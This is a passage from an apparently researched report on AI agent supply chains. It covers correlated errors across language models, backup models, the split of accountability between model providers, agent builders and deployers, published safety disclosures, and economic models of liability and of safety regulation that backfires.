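U(H) is the expected value of the first hire when the firm hiring first relies on its staff. U(AH) is the expected value of the second hire when the firm hiring second relies on its staff and its rival has used the algorithm. U(HH) is the expected value of that second hire when the rival has also relied on its own staff. U(AH) is lower than U(HH) because a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates. If the algorithm's accuracy is slightly above this level, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither used it.

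The proof requires that a ranking's first choice be better on average than its second, even when an equally accurate ranking disagrees about who should come first. It also requires that the firm hiring second benefit from a less accurate rival. Agents that choose job applicants or suppliers from a common pool might compete in this way, but hotel guests who change their dates don't. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

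Using different models avoids the problem only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

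Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points in the set of 71 models. Accuracy mattered more. Agreement on wrong answers was about five points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, and it rose further if both models were accurate. A customer who switches between leading providers may therefore get many of the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though neither company had publicly stated any connection between the models.

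Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score résumés and then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose a quarter at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of language models, about 20% got none, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and 75% would get no interview.

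The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. If every firm used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms picked applicants at random. Firms fared worst with a single shared model and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more accurate than a random mix, although their errors were more alike.

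Some of the agreement between models may come from the questions. Two unrelated models could easily make the same mistake if a question is hard or one wrong answer is especially tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed both sets of questions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), adjusting for difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

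That doesn't prove that the models are independent, since researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, and their similarity emerged only when the researchers added other companies' models. In the larger and more varied set, models still formed groups that seemed to match their origins, and the researchers conclude that some monoculture is real.

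A high correlation can also come from how researchers measure errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the outcomes were yes, forecasters who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share a blind spot.

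For a company choosing a backup model, whether the two models fail together matters more than why. A backup that gets the same hard question wrong doesn't help, even if the models have nothing else in common.

### What a backup model can do

The usual protection is automatic fallback, in which the harness sends a request to a second model if the first fails. If two providers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time, which cuts downtime from about 88 hours a year to 53 minutes. But the two may fail together, because they share a cloud company or because customers diverted from the first overload the second. If the backup is down 10% of the time when the main provider is down, both are down for nearly nine hours a year. Windsurf's shortage shows that a second source also needs enough spare capacity to take over.

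When a model fails, switching to another from the same provider is sometimes enough to keep a product working. GitHub (2026) reported that up to 14% of requests to one GPT model in Copilot failed in January 2026, while every other model kept working. When 6% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in February, users received automatic notices suggesting alternatives, and GitHub said it was improving its automatic switching (*Incident with Copilot*, 2026). On 3 September, however, trouble at Anthropic caused errors in five Claude models at once in Cursor, according to Pingoru (2026), so backups from Anthropic alone would have been little use.

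The agent builder could instead buy the same model through a second host. That would have protected it from most of the faults in August 2025, with little change in how its product behaved. A second host wouldn't help if the provider or a government withdrew the model everywhere, or if the weakness was in the model itself. A different company's model would protect the builder against a withdrawal but might have some of the same weaknesses.

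A backup can also cause new problems, because an agent's behaviour depends on the model and harness together. The hotel's builder may have spent months adjusting the agent's instructions to suit one model. A backup model might format a tool call differently or apply the $100 refund limit less strictly. If the switch happens mid-task, the backup has to continue from steps it did not choose. A fallback from another Claude model to Fable 5 could also change how long the provider keeps guests' messages. Builders therefore have to test the whole agent with each backup, which takes time and money for a model they may rarely use.

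A harness usually falls back to another model when a request returns an error or takes too long. In August 2025, many of the faulty answers looked normal, so a harness that watched only for errors would have kept using the degraded model. Catching such faults requires checking the answers, for example by sending several models the same question and comparing their replies. This works only if the models don't all make the same mistake.

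Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models for this purpose. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much structure the replies shared. Pairs whose replies shared less structure also chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten separate tests. Tieman and Markou then had groups of five models decide by majority vote. Groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, and they have not yet tried the method on agents that use tools, but choosing models this way is better grounded than assuming that two brands are independent.

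### When the provider fixes the model

Products that depend on a provider also benefit from its fixes. When Anthropic corrected its routing in September 2025, agent builders got the improvement without changing their own products. Reports from users of many products had helped Anthropic's engineers find the faults.

Repairs can reach some platforms before others. When Anthropic published its account, the routing fix was complete on its own platforms and on Vertex AI but still rolling out on Bedrock. A repair can also expose a hidden fault. The compiler bug came to light because engineers had rewritten some code to solve an older problem and removed a temporary workaround that had been hiding it. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, as Airbnb does with Qwen, avoids such surprises, but its engineers have to find and install every improvement themselves.

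## What each company in the chain controls, sees and discloses

When a hotel's AI agent moves the wrong guest's booking, the hotel can produce the instructions it wrote and the record that changed. It can't show why the model picked one guest over another with the same surname, because the model runs on another company's servers. The model provider could study the model but may never have heard of the hotel. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that knowledge about AI products is routinely split between companies in this way, while most work on accountability has assumed a single organisation.

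### How far each company can see

Their argument starts from how companies now make software. An application often calls services that other companies run, and the data passing between these services links the companies. For example, a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which gets its readings from thermometers that other people own. The guest's request links the hotel's agent builder, model provider and reservation company in the same way. Each company does something the others need, although some may not know of each other and never decided to work together.

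Because the outcome depends on all these contributions, Cobbe and colleagues conclude that several companies share responsibility for it and that typically none of them controls the whole chain. They think some contributors matter less than others, and that some provide only supporting services with no real effect on the outcome. They also accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account, but they worry that a regulator who picks the wrong company will demand explanations and corrections that the company can't provide.

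Each company also has a limited view of the others. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company cannot see who else contributes or what they do. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest of the chain. The hotel knows its agent builder and may know which model the builder rents, but it is unlikely to know who labelled the model's training data. The model provider knows the agent builder as a customer. The provider's servers receive the hotel's instructions inside every prompt, but its staff may never look at them.

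A company can know who its supplier is without knowing how the supplier's product works, and assessing a risk usually requires knowing both how the product works and how it is used. Suppose the model picks the wrong record in 2% of searches that return two similar names, and 5% of the hotel's requests lead to such a search. The agent would then choose the wrong booking about once in every 1,000 requests (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). The model provider might be able to measure the error rate, but only the hotel or its agent builder could find out how often such searches occur. A company also can't tell which records to keep if it doesn't know who might later ask for an explanation.

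Cobbe and colleagues estimated the horizon of one or two steps from how cloud services work, without surveying companies about what they knew of their suppliers. The horizon limits what a company can explain more than it limits whether the company faces consequences. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, interprets the paper's argument to mean that it may be impossible to tell which company, or combination of companies, caused a given output. The reviewer still considers several older ways of holding multiple parties liable to be useful models.

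### Why one organisation is easier

In a ministry or a large firm, work is also divided among many people, but its head can order each department to open its files. The hotel can't order a model provider to do anything beyond what a contract between them requires, and in most cases they have no contract.

When Nissenbaum wrote about software in 1996, a vendor might use modules from other companies, but it typically built them into one finished product. Now many suppliers run their components themselves and can change them after the sale.

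The companies involved can also differ between requests. Changing a date involves the reservation system, while a refund also involves a payment company. If the usual model is down, a backup may bring in a different model provider. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the full list of participants may become clear only afterwards, whereas an organisation normally knows its departments in advance.

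Bargaining power is uneven as well. A large provider depends little on any one customer, but that customer's product may not work without the provider's service. A small agent builder therefore has little leverage to see a provider's internal test results.

### Three products compared

Three products in the AI Agent Index show how differently companies can divide the work. Staufer and colleagues chose ChatGPT Agent as an example of a chat product, Perplexity's Comet as a browser agent and HubSpot's Breeze as a platform for business tasks.

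| Part | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI | Mainly outside providers | OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
| Harness | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot |
| Agent design | OpenAI | Perplexity | Customers, using HubSpot's templates |
| Tools | OpenAI's virtual browser and terminal, plus outside websites | Perplexity's browser, plus outside websites | Mostly HubSpot's own databases |
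| Deployment | OpenAI hosts the computer; users approve sensitive steps | Users set tasks in Perplexity's browser | Customers choose triggers and approvals on HubSpot's platform |

The entry for Comet's model is inferred from the Index's general finding that, outside China, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own proprietary models. Perplexity depends on other companies for the model, but it has direct access to the place where the agent acts because it makes the browser. HubSpot may see only part of what its customers do with their agents. All three companies have limited control over what happens in tools that other companies run.

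The products also leave different decisions to the user. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a sensitive step such as checkout, while Comet works on its own once the user has given it a task.

### A Breeze agent from both sides

A business makes a Breeze agent by filling in fields in a prompt that HubSpot wrote. The business also chooses which actions need a person's approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent during a task.

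HubSpot can't foresee every use. If the hotel sets up an agent to write to past guests, and its staff have been using the notes field in each guest's record for complaints and medical needs, the agent might mention a guest's illness in a promotional email. HubSpot designed the template without knowing what would be in the notes. The hotel knows what they contain, but it can't inspect the model to find out when private details are likely to end up in an email. It can only try the agent on sample records and read the results. HubSpot can run far more tests, but it also rents the model and can't examine its inner workings.

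Breeze mainly works with HubSpot's own databases, which Staufer and colleagues consider a natural limit on the harm it can do elsewhere. That limit may be weakening, because the default settings include connections to outside systems such as Notion and Zapier, according to Adversa AI's security rating, *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*.

The model behind an agent can also change. Digital Applied, citing HubSpot's developer changelog, reports that on 12 January 2026 HubSpot automatically moved existing agents in Breeze Studio, its tool for customising agents, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Three of HubSpot's ready-made agents stayed on their existing models. Customers could have learned of the move from the changelog, but instructions they had written and tested with one model now ran on another.

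HubSpot has also added a supplier. The Index recorded only OpenAI models in Breeze at the end of 2025, but Adversa AI now also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Webs' *HubSpot AI and Customer Data* lists this model too, and says HubSpot uses it for agents. Customers may well get better results from such a change, but they don't control it.

### What companies publish about safety

Customers who can't inspect an agent's parts often can't find public information about its safety either. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents: guardrails (technical limits on harmful actions), sandboxing, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmark results, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 fields, or 56%. The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents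 and 44% for chat products.

The gap between business platforms and browser agents is too small to mean much. There are only five browser agents, so filling in one more field for one of them would lower the group's share of empty fields by 2.5 percentage points. In earlier figures, from the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, browser agents did slightly worse than business platforms, at 64% against 63%. Chat products do better in both sets of figures, partly because the category includes several products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish more about safety than most companies.

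Some fields may be empty because nobody had reported a problem. The Index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight agents, so this could explain as many as 22 of the empty fields. Excluding that category would lower the overall share of empty fields only slightly, to about 54%.

Test results are especially scarce. Companies disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there is no information about outside testing for 23. A company may also mention a test without publishing the findings. For example, the security firm PacketLabs tried to break into Breeze, but HubSpot has not published the methods or results. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* lists the same three security frameworks for each of 14 agents, from one that handles customer support to one that suggests blog topics. A customer can learn from this which guidance HubSpot refers to, but not how often an agent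 makes a mistake.

Staufer and colleagues give two different counts of agents with their own system cards, the documents in which companies report safety tests. They list four in their findings: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they list only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The lower count is correct for Claude Code. The AI Agent Index's entry *Claude Code* cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, but no separate card for the product. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use doesn't appear under that name among the 30 products in the Index.

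The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, on the project's website, states the claim more carefully. Of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, the same four have published safety evaluations of how they behave as agents. Four is therefore a reasonable count of agents with some published testing of this kind, but two have a dedicated card, or three if Codex has one.

### Safety settings left to the customer

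Companies that sell finished agents to consumers tend to build in some protection. Eight of the 30 agents limit what their tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file contains unwanted instructions for the agent. Platforms where customers build their own agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce's Agentforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in ones. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe ways for customers to set up guardrails but no sandboxing. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents.

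Leaving some of these settings to the customer makes sense. The hotel, not HubSpot, knows that refunds above $100 should go to the front desk. But a hotel manager may not know that prompt injection exists, and an optional defence does nothing until someone turns it on. The platform is much better placed to handle dangers that all its customers share.

Business platforms also usually leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The hotel's guests might therefore depend on the hotel to tell them, even though the agent builder wrote the software.

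### What companies may know but not publish

A company may have done safety work even if the relevant field in the Index is empty, as Comet shows. Staufer and colleagues found no outside testing of Comet in the public record up to the end of 2025. But Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it before launch, in April 2025. Trail of Bits published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* on 20 February 2026, the same day that the University of Cambridge publicised the Index and described Comet as one of the least transparent agents.

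The auditors found weaknesses that could expose users' private email, and Perplexity's security lead says the company fixed them before launch. Comet had been tested, but no tests had been published, so people who used it in 2025 had to decide whether to trust it without knowing about the audit.

Agent builders can also get information from their suppliers that the public never sees. HubSpot said in July 2026 that it reviews its AI suppliers' security and privacy practices, and that its contracts with them include commitments on security, privacy and incident response. It also forbids them to train their models on its customers' data. The Index uses public sources, so it would mostly leave out these arrangements. The terms HubSpot describes all concern data handling, though, and it doesn't mention receiving test results on how the models behave as agents.

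Under HubSpot's terms, its suppliers keep no data after processing it, wherever possible. This protects the people in the customer's records, but it may make mistakes harder to study, because a supplier that keeps no prompts or answers can't examine a request that went wrong. Any investigation would then depend on what HubSpot or its customer had saved.

HubSpot publishes a list of the companies that process its customers' data, so customers can see its direct suppliers. For processing locations in Europe, HubSpot refers them to OpenAI, Amazon's cloud service and Google. Amazon and Google both sell access to Anthropic's model, Claude, so HubSpot may be getting it through one of them. In that case, a customer could read the whole list without learning whose model was answering.

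In more recent legal research, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also doubt that enough information gets through. They write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that knowledge of risks stays with individual companies, "most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality". As "most likely" suggests, this is an informed guess. They studied regulation and existing research, not a sample of private contracts. Microsoft, which sells both cloud services and agents, funded the work.

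Reed and colleagues give two other reasons a warning may never reach the user. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from how two companies' components work together. For instance, a reservation system might list guests with the same surname by date of booking, and a model might tend to pick the first name on a list. Neither behaviour is a fault by itself, so neither company would think to warn the other. Better contracts wouldn't solve this, because nobody has the information until someone tests the components together.

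Companies that use open-weight models may get even less information. Airbnb and DoorDash have no commercial agreements with the Chinese developers whose models they run, so they may have to rely on what those developers publish. The main document is usually a model card, which describes a model and its limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety sections of these cards often just warn that a model "may generate harmful content". These sections frequently leave out how the developer tested the model, which failures it found and what kinds of attack weaken the safeguards.

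A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough its model card was, while who developed it mattered much more. The cards also often omit whether a model learned its safety behaviour from another company's model, so a business could download two models to compare them without realising that both had learned the same behaviour from a third. It could, however, test the downloaded models itself for as long as it liked.

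Several measures could help companies see further along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and having AI providers ask new customers what they plan to do, much as banks do. They concede that a provider's checks would reveal only one or two steps of the chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, adds that information also has to flow back to suppliers, so that a business that notices a problem can report it to the supplier best placed to fix it. The hotel may be the first to learn that the agent confuses guests with the same surname, but its report will help other hotels only if the agent builder acts on it or passes it on.

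### Products with one evident owner

OpenAI is clearly responsible for ChatGPT Agent because it trains the model, builds the harness and runs the virtual computer on which the agent works. It can test these parts together, and its system card for the agent covers risks including jailbreaks, false statements and dangerous uses. Staufer and colleagues note that the developers of most chat agents can't coordinate safety in this way because they depend on another company's model.

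OpenAI owns the model and the harness in AgentKit, but the customer designs the agent. An agent could therefore use OpenAI's technology throughout and still fail because of something the customer left out of the design.

Tools also bring in other companies. HubSpot lets customers connect their accounts to ChatGPT so that it can search their sales records. HubSpot's permissions determine which records each person can reach, and its usage limits apply. HubSpot describes ChatGPT as a third-party service covered by the customer's own terms with OpenAI. It offers a similar connection to Claude. HubSpot is therefore the agent builder when a customer uses Breeze and the tool provider when the same customer uses ChatGPT. If ChatGPT showed a junior salesperson a confidential deal, the cause could be a permission the customer had set incorrectly in HubSpot, and OpenAI might have no way to detect the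 mistake.

Claude Code also supports MCP, the common standard for connecting tools, and works with open-source plugins that strangers may have written. By default, it asks before it edits files or runs commands, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic is clearly accountable for the model, the harness and those default settings. It has much less control over a plugin that a user installs and allows to run without approval.

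An agent can also act on websites whose owners have no agreement with its maker. If a guest asked ChatGPT Agent to change a booking on a hotel's website, the hotel would be dealing with OpenAI's software without having chosen it. The hotel might not even know that an agent had used its site, though the guest would know which company made the agent.

OpenAI's approval step also gives the user a part in the outcome. The same chat window can answer a question or make a purchase, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not expect a request to have real consequences. A user who approves a checkout makes the final decision, but may not have seen that the agent chose the wrong dates several steps earlier.

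## Why each company can gain by leaving safety to another

A company that sees only part of a supply chain may not know which precautions an agent needs. Even a company that does know may save money by leaving them to someone else.

### One precaution each

Suppose one model provider and one agent builder supply the hotel's agent. In a given year, the agent might mix up enough guests to cause a loss of 100 (in thousands of dollars, say). The provider could spend 10 on training the model to ask a question when two records match, and the builder could spend 10 on a check of the booking number. These invented figures give the expected costs, which are the spending plus the chance of the loss times 100:

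| Who spends | Chance of the loss | Total expected cost | Cost to each company if they split the loss equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48% | 48 | 24 |
| One | 30% | 40 | 25 for the one that spends, 15 for the other |
| Both | 12% | 32 | 16 |

Both companies should spend on precautions, because the total cost is lowest when they do. But when they split the loss, each expects to pay less by not spending, whatever the other does. If the builder doesn't spend, the provider expects to pay 24 without its own precaution and 25 with it. If the builder does spend, the provider expects to pay 15 without the precaution and 16 with it. The builder faces the same choice, so neither spends, and each expects to pay 24 instead of the 16 it would expect to pay if both spent.

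Each precaution costs 10 and reduces the expected loss by 18, but the company that buys it gets only half of that saving, 9. If the precaution cost 8, both companies would buy it. The problem affects precautions that cost between 9 and 18, which are worth taking but too expensive for a company that gets half the benefit.

Splitting the loss unequally doesn't solve this. A company has to bear more than about 56% of the loss (10 ÷ 18) for its precaution to save it money, and two companies can't both bear that much. If the builder bears the whole loss, only the builder spends. If guests bear it all, neither company has a financial reason to spend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning, which comes from Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, to the chains of companies behind agents. Where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party with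 nothing at stake will tend to spend too little.

A vertically integrated company that had to pay for the loss would face the total cost itself, so it would take both precautions.

### Putting the loss on the careless company

Now suppose a court makes a company bear the whole loss if it alone failed to take care, and otherwise splits the loss between the two. If the builder is careful, the provider expects to pay 16 with its precaution and 30 without. If the builder is careless, the figures are 10 and 24. Each company now does best by taking its precaution, whatever the other does.

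Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, reach a similar result with two firms that dump waste at one landfill. In their version, a careless firm owes only the additional damage that care would have prevented. For the hotel's agent, that would be 18 if the other company was careful, which is still more than the 10 that the precaution costs. But if the court charged the careless company only half of the additional damage, it would owe 9, which is less than the precaution costs. The guests would bear the other half, because the careful company would owe nothing.

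This works only if the court can observe who took care, though it needn't always be right. Both companies will still spend on precautions if, when exactly one has been careless, the court blames the right one more than 53% of the time. If each precaution cost 15, both would still be worth taking, but the court would have to be right more than 70% of the time. Expensive precautions therefore depend more on good evidence. Courts may also blame someone other than the two companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes "blame leakage" from an AI system to its user among mock jurors. If courts shifted blame in this way, both companies would have less to lose.

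The careless company must also be able to pay. A builder with assets of 20 can't lose more than 20, so if the provider is careful, carelessness would cost the builder an expected 6, which is less than the precaution costs. Making the other company cover the shortfall can help, but Kornhauser and Revesz find that if the combined bill is more than that company can pay, it too may act as though it had little to lose. They call this a "domino" effect.

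### Why dividing the loss exactly isn't enough

If nobody can observe care, another option is to charge each company the full loss. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* says that in accidents generally, each party needs to face 100% of the damages, instead of splitting them. In the example, each company would then spend on care regardless of what the other did, because spending would lower its expected cost from 48 to 40 if the other did not spend, and from 30 to 22 if it did. But after an accident the two companies would pay a total of 200 for a loss of 100.

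The economist Bengt Holmstrom showed that this difficulty is general. His *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers people who produce something together when nobody can see how hard each one works. "Moral hazard" here means the temptation to make less effort because others bear part of the loss. Holmstrom found that no rule that exactly divides the team's output among its members can lead every member to choose the best level of effort.

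Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short version of the argument. At the best level, one more small unit of effort by any member adds just as much output as it costs that member. If the member keeps only part of the additional output, the last unit isn't worth making. Every member must therefore keep all of what their own last unit adds. If s₁ is the first member's share of a small change in output, and the team has n members, this requires:

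s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = n

If output is divided exactly, the same shares must add up to 1, which is impossible with more than one member. This argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, but sudden penalties fail too. If output falls, nobody knows who put in less effort, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. Those cuts add up to more than the lost output, but an exact division can reduce total pay only by the amount lost.

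The theorem has several assumptions:

- Members choose their effort once, independently, and can adjust it by any small amount.
- More effort always adds output, at a rate that never rises, and each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.
- Output depends only on effort, without any luck, and the total is all that anyone can observe.
- Members value money at face value, so they don't mind risk.
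- The best outcome requires some effort from everyone and is worth more than it costs.

The hotel example is simpler in that each company either takes a precaution or doesn't, which is why an equal split can work when the precaution is cheap. It also involves luck. In both cases, though, the trouble arises because each company pays for all of its own care and gets only part of the benefit.

One solution is to stop dividing all of the output among the team. Border shows that a team can reach the best level if each member gets a fixed payment when output meets the target and nothing when it falls short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that members who missed the target would want to cancel this contract and share what they had produced. They could promise that output to an outsider, but then the outsider would gain from their failure. A fine paid to the state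 could serve the same purpose for AI companies, since the money would leave the chain.

Rasmusen shows that exact division can also work if members dislike risk enough, or can lose enough, under a contract that punishes members at random when output is low. A model provider seems unlikely to sign such a contract. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that measuring several results separately can also help. With two companies that each make one choice, the paper's condition requires at least three measures. An agent's operators might separately record wrong bookings, staff corrections and requests for clarification, which would reveal more about how careful the two companies were than the total loss alone.

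### When a weak safety rule backfires

A regulator could instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with two companies, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. These correspond roughly to a model provider and an agent builder.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum for one or both companies. The two then agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Either can also walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are:

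Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches and β₁ is the final level. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set the costs, which rise faster and faster as a company adds safety.

Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1. If the companies share revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

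Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can then spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist still makes a small profit of 0.04, so it doesn't withdraw. The developer's profit rises to 0.2, and safety falls to 0.4. Without the rule, the developer wouldn't have gained by doing this, because a specialist starting from nothing would have stopped at 0.25.

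Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

Stronger rules on both companies can instead raise both safety and profits. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies couldn't rely on a promise to reach these levels, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would also double safety, but with the same equal split, the specialist would make no profit.

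The backfiring result depends on the developer moving first and knowing that the specialist will make up any shortfall. It also depends on the companies fixing their revenue shares before either invests, so the developer keeps the same share after cutting back. The model assumes that customers pay more for safety, that companies always obey the rules and that costs rise in a particular way, although Laufer and colleagues expect the proof to work for some similar cost formulas.

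*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result using other assumptions. It assumes that one provider serves several competing companies, invests in safety first, and then bargains with each company over the fee, so the provider earns less from a less safe model. Under these assumptions, a minimum standard for the companies' products never reduces the provider's investment, although a very strict standard could lead companies to stop using the provider's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's cost formula and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

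In Tsoy's analysis, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but still invests in safety because customers will pay more for a safer model. It may invest too little because it gets only part of what its customers gain. Competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

A provider has a much stronger reason to fix a weakness that affects all its customers than one that affects only hotels. Suppose that in the hotel example the provider's precaution still cost 10 in total but protected 20 builders' products, and that the provider bore half of every loss. The provider would then save 180.

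Both papers are theoretical, so they show what could happen and not how often it does. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the paper's main welfare measure doesn't directly count harm to consumers from accidents.

### Reputation, repeat business and large customers

Companies can lose more from an accident than their share of the damages. In the hotel example, a fairly small loss of future sales would change the outcome. If each company expected an accident to cost it another 6 in lost business, on top of half the damages, both would take the precaution.

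Evidence from other industries suggests that companies suffer reputational losses mainly when they harm their own customers or investors. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how the market value of firms changed after British financial regulators penalised them. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when customers or investors had suffered, but there was no such effect when the victims were third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss can be attributed to reputation.

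The stranded guest is a customer of the hotel but a third party to the model provider. If the same pattern holds for AI, the hotel will face the most reputational pressure. It can pass some of that pressure on by complaining to the agent builder or switching to another one, but little of it may reach the provider.

*RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in products built on language models, found damage to the deployer's reputation in almost 90% of incidents. About a fifth of those cases had severe consequences for the deployer, who often had to take the system offline. The 90% figure is weak evidence about failures in general, because unpublicised failures are much less likely to end up in such a collection.

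Companies don't always respond to publicised incidents, either. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. Only 48 had a response tagged in the database, but its editors didn't start tagging responses until 2023. There was little or no formal response to many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. A company may have fixed the problem without saying so.

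Companies that work together repeatedly have another reason to take care. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes the standard result in economics that people who work together repeatedly can sustain full effort by rewarding each other for it. Suppose the provider and the builder face the same choice every year, and each promises to take care for as long as the other does. A company that is careless gains 1 this year but loses 8 in every later year, once the other company stops taking care too. If each could see what the other did, the promises would hold even with only a one in nine chance of working together for another year.

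In practice, the two companies might see only whether an accident happened, not how careful the other had been. If both permanently stopped taking care after the first accident, their promise to take care would hold as long as the chance of another year together was at least 43%. But accidents happen in 12% of years even when both companies are careful, so their cooperation would last about eight years on average. A provider with thousands of customers might not track a small builder's care at all. The provider can also cut off most of a builder's access at short notice, as Anthropic did to Windsurf.

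Large customers have more power over a supplier because it notices when they leave. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) summarises a study that compared 168 firms caught in fraud with 168 similar firms to see whether large customers left or bought less. According to the summary, fraud was costly for both the firms and their large customers. A customer that would also lose by leaving may hesitate to leave, and customers are less likely to know about weak precautions than about a fraud that has already been exposed.

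Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Large customers can also make demands before anything goes wrong, as HubSpot does in its contracts with AI suppliers. A commitment to test how a model handles two guests with the same surname would give the provider a reason to run that test, if HubSpot could check the results.

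## Why safety tests of a model do not settle the safety of an agent built on it

A model provider could run that test and find that its model always asks which guest is writing. The hotel's agent might still move the wrong booking, because the agent builder's instructions, tools and memory would differ from those in the test. How far a model's test result carries over to an agent depends on how much the harness changes the model's behaviour. Researchers have measured this by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness.

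### One model in several harnesses

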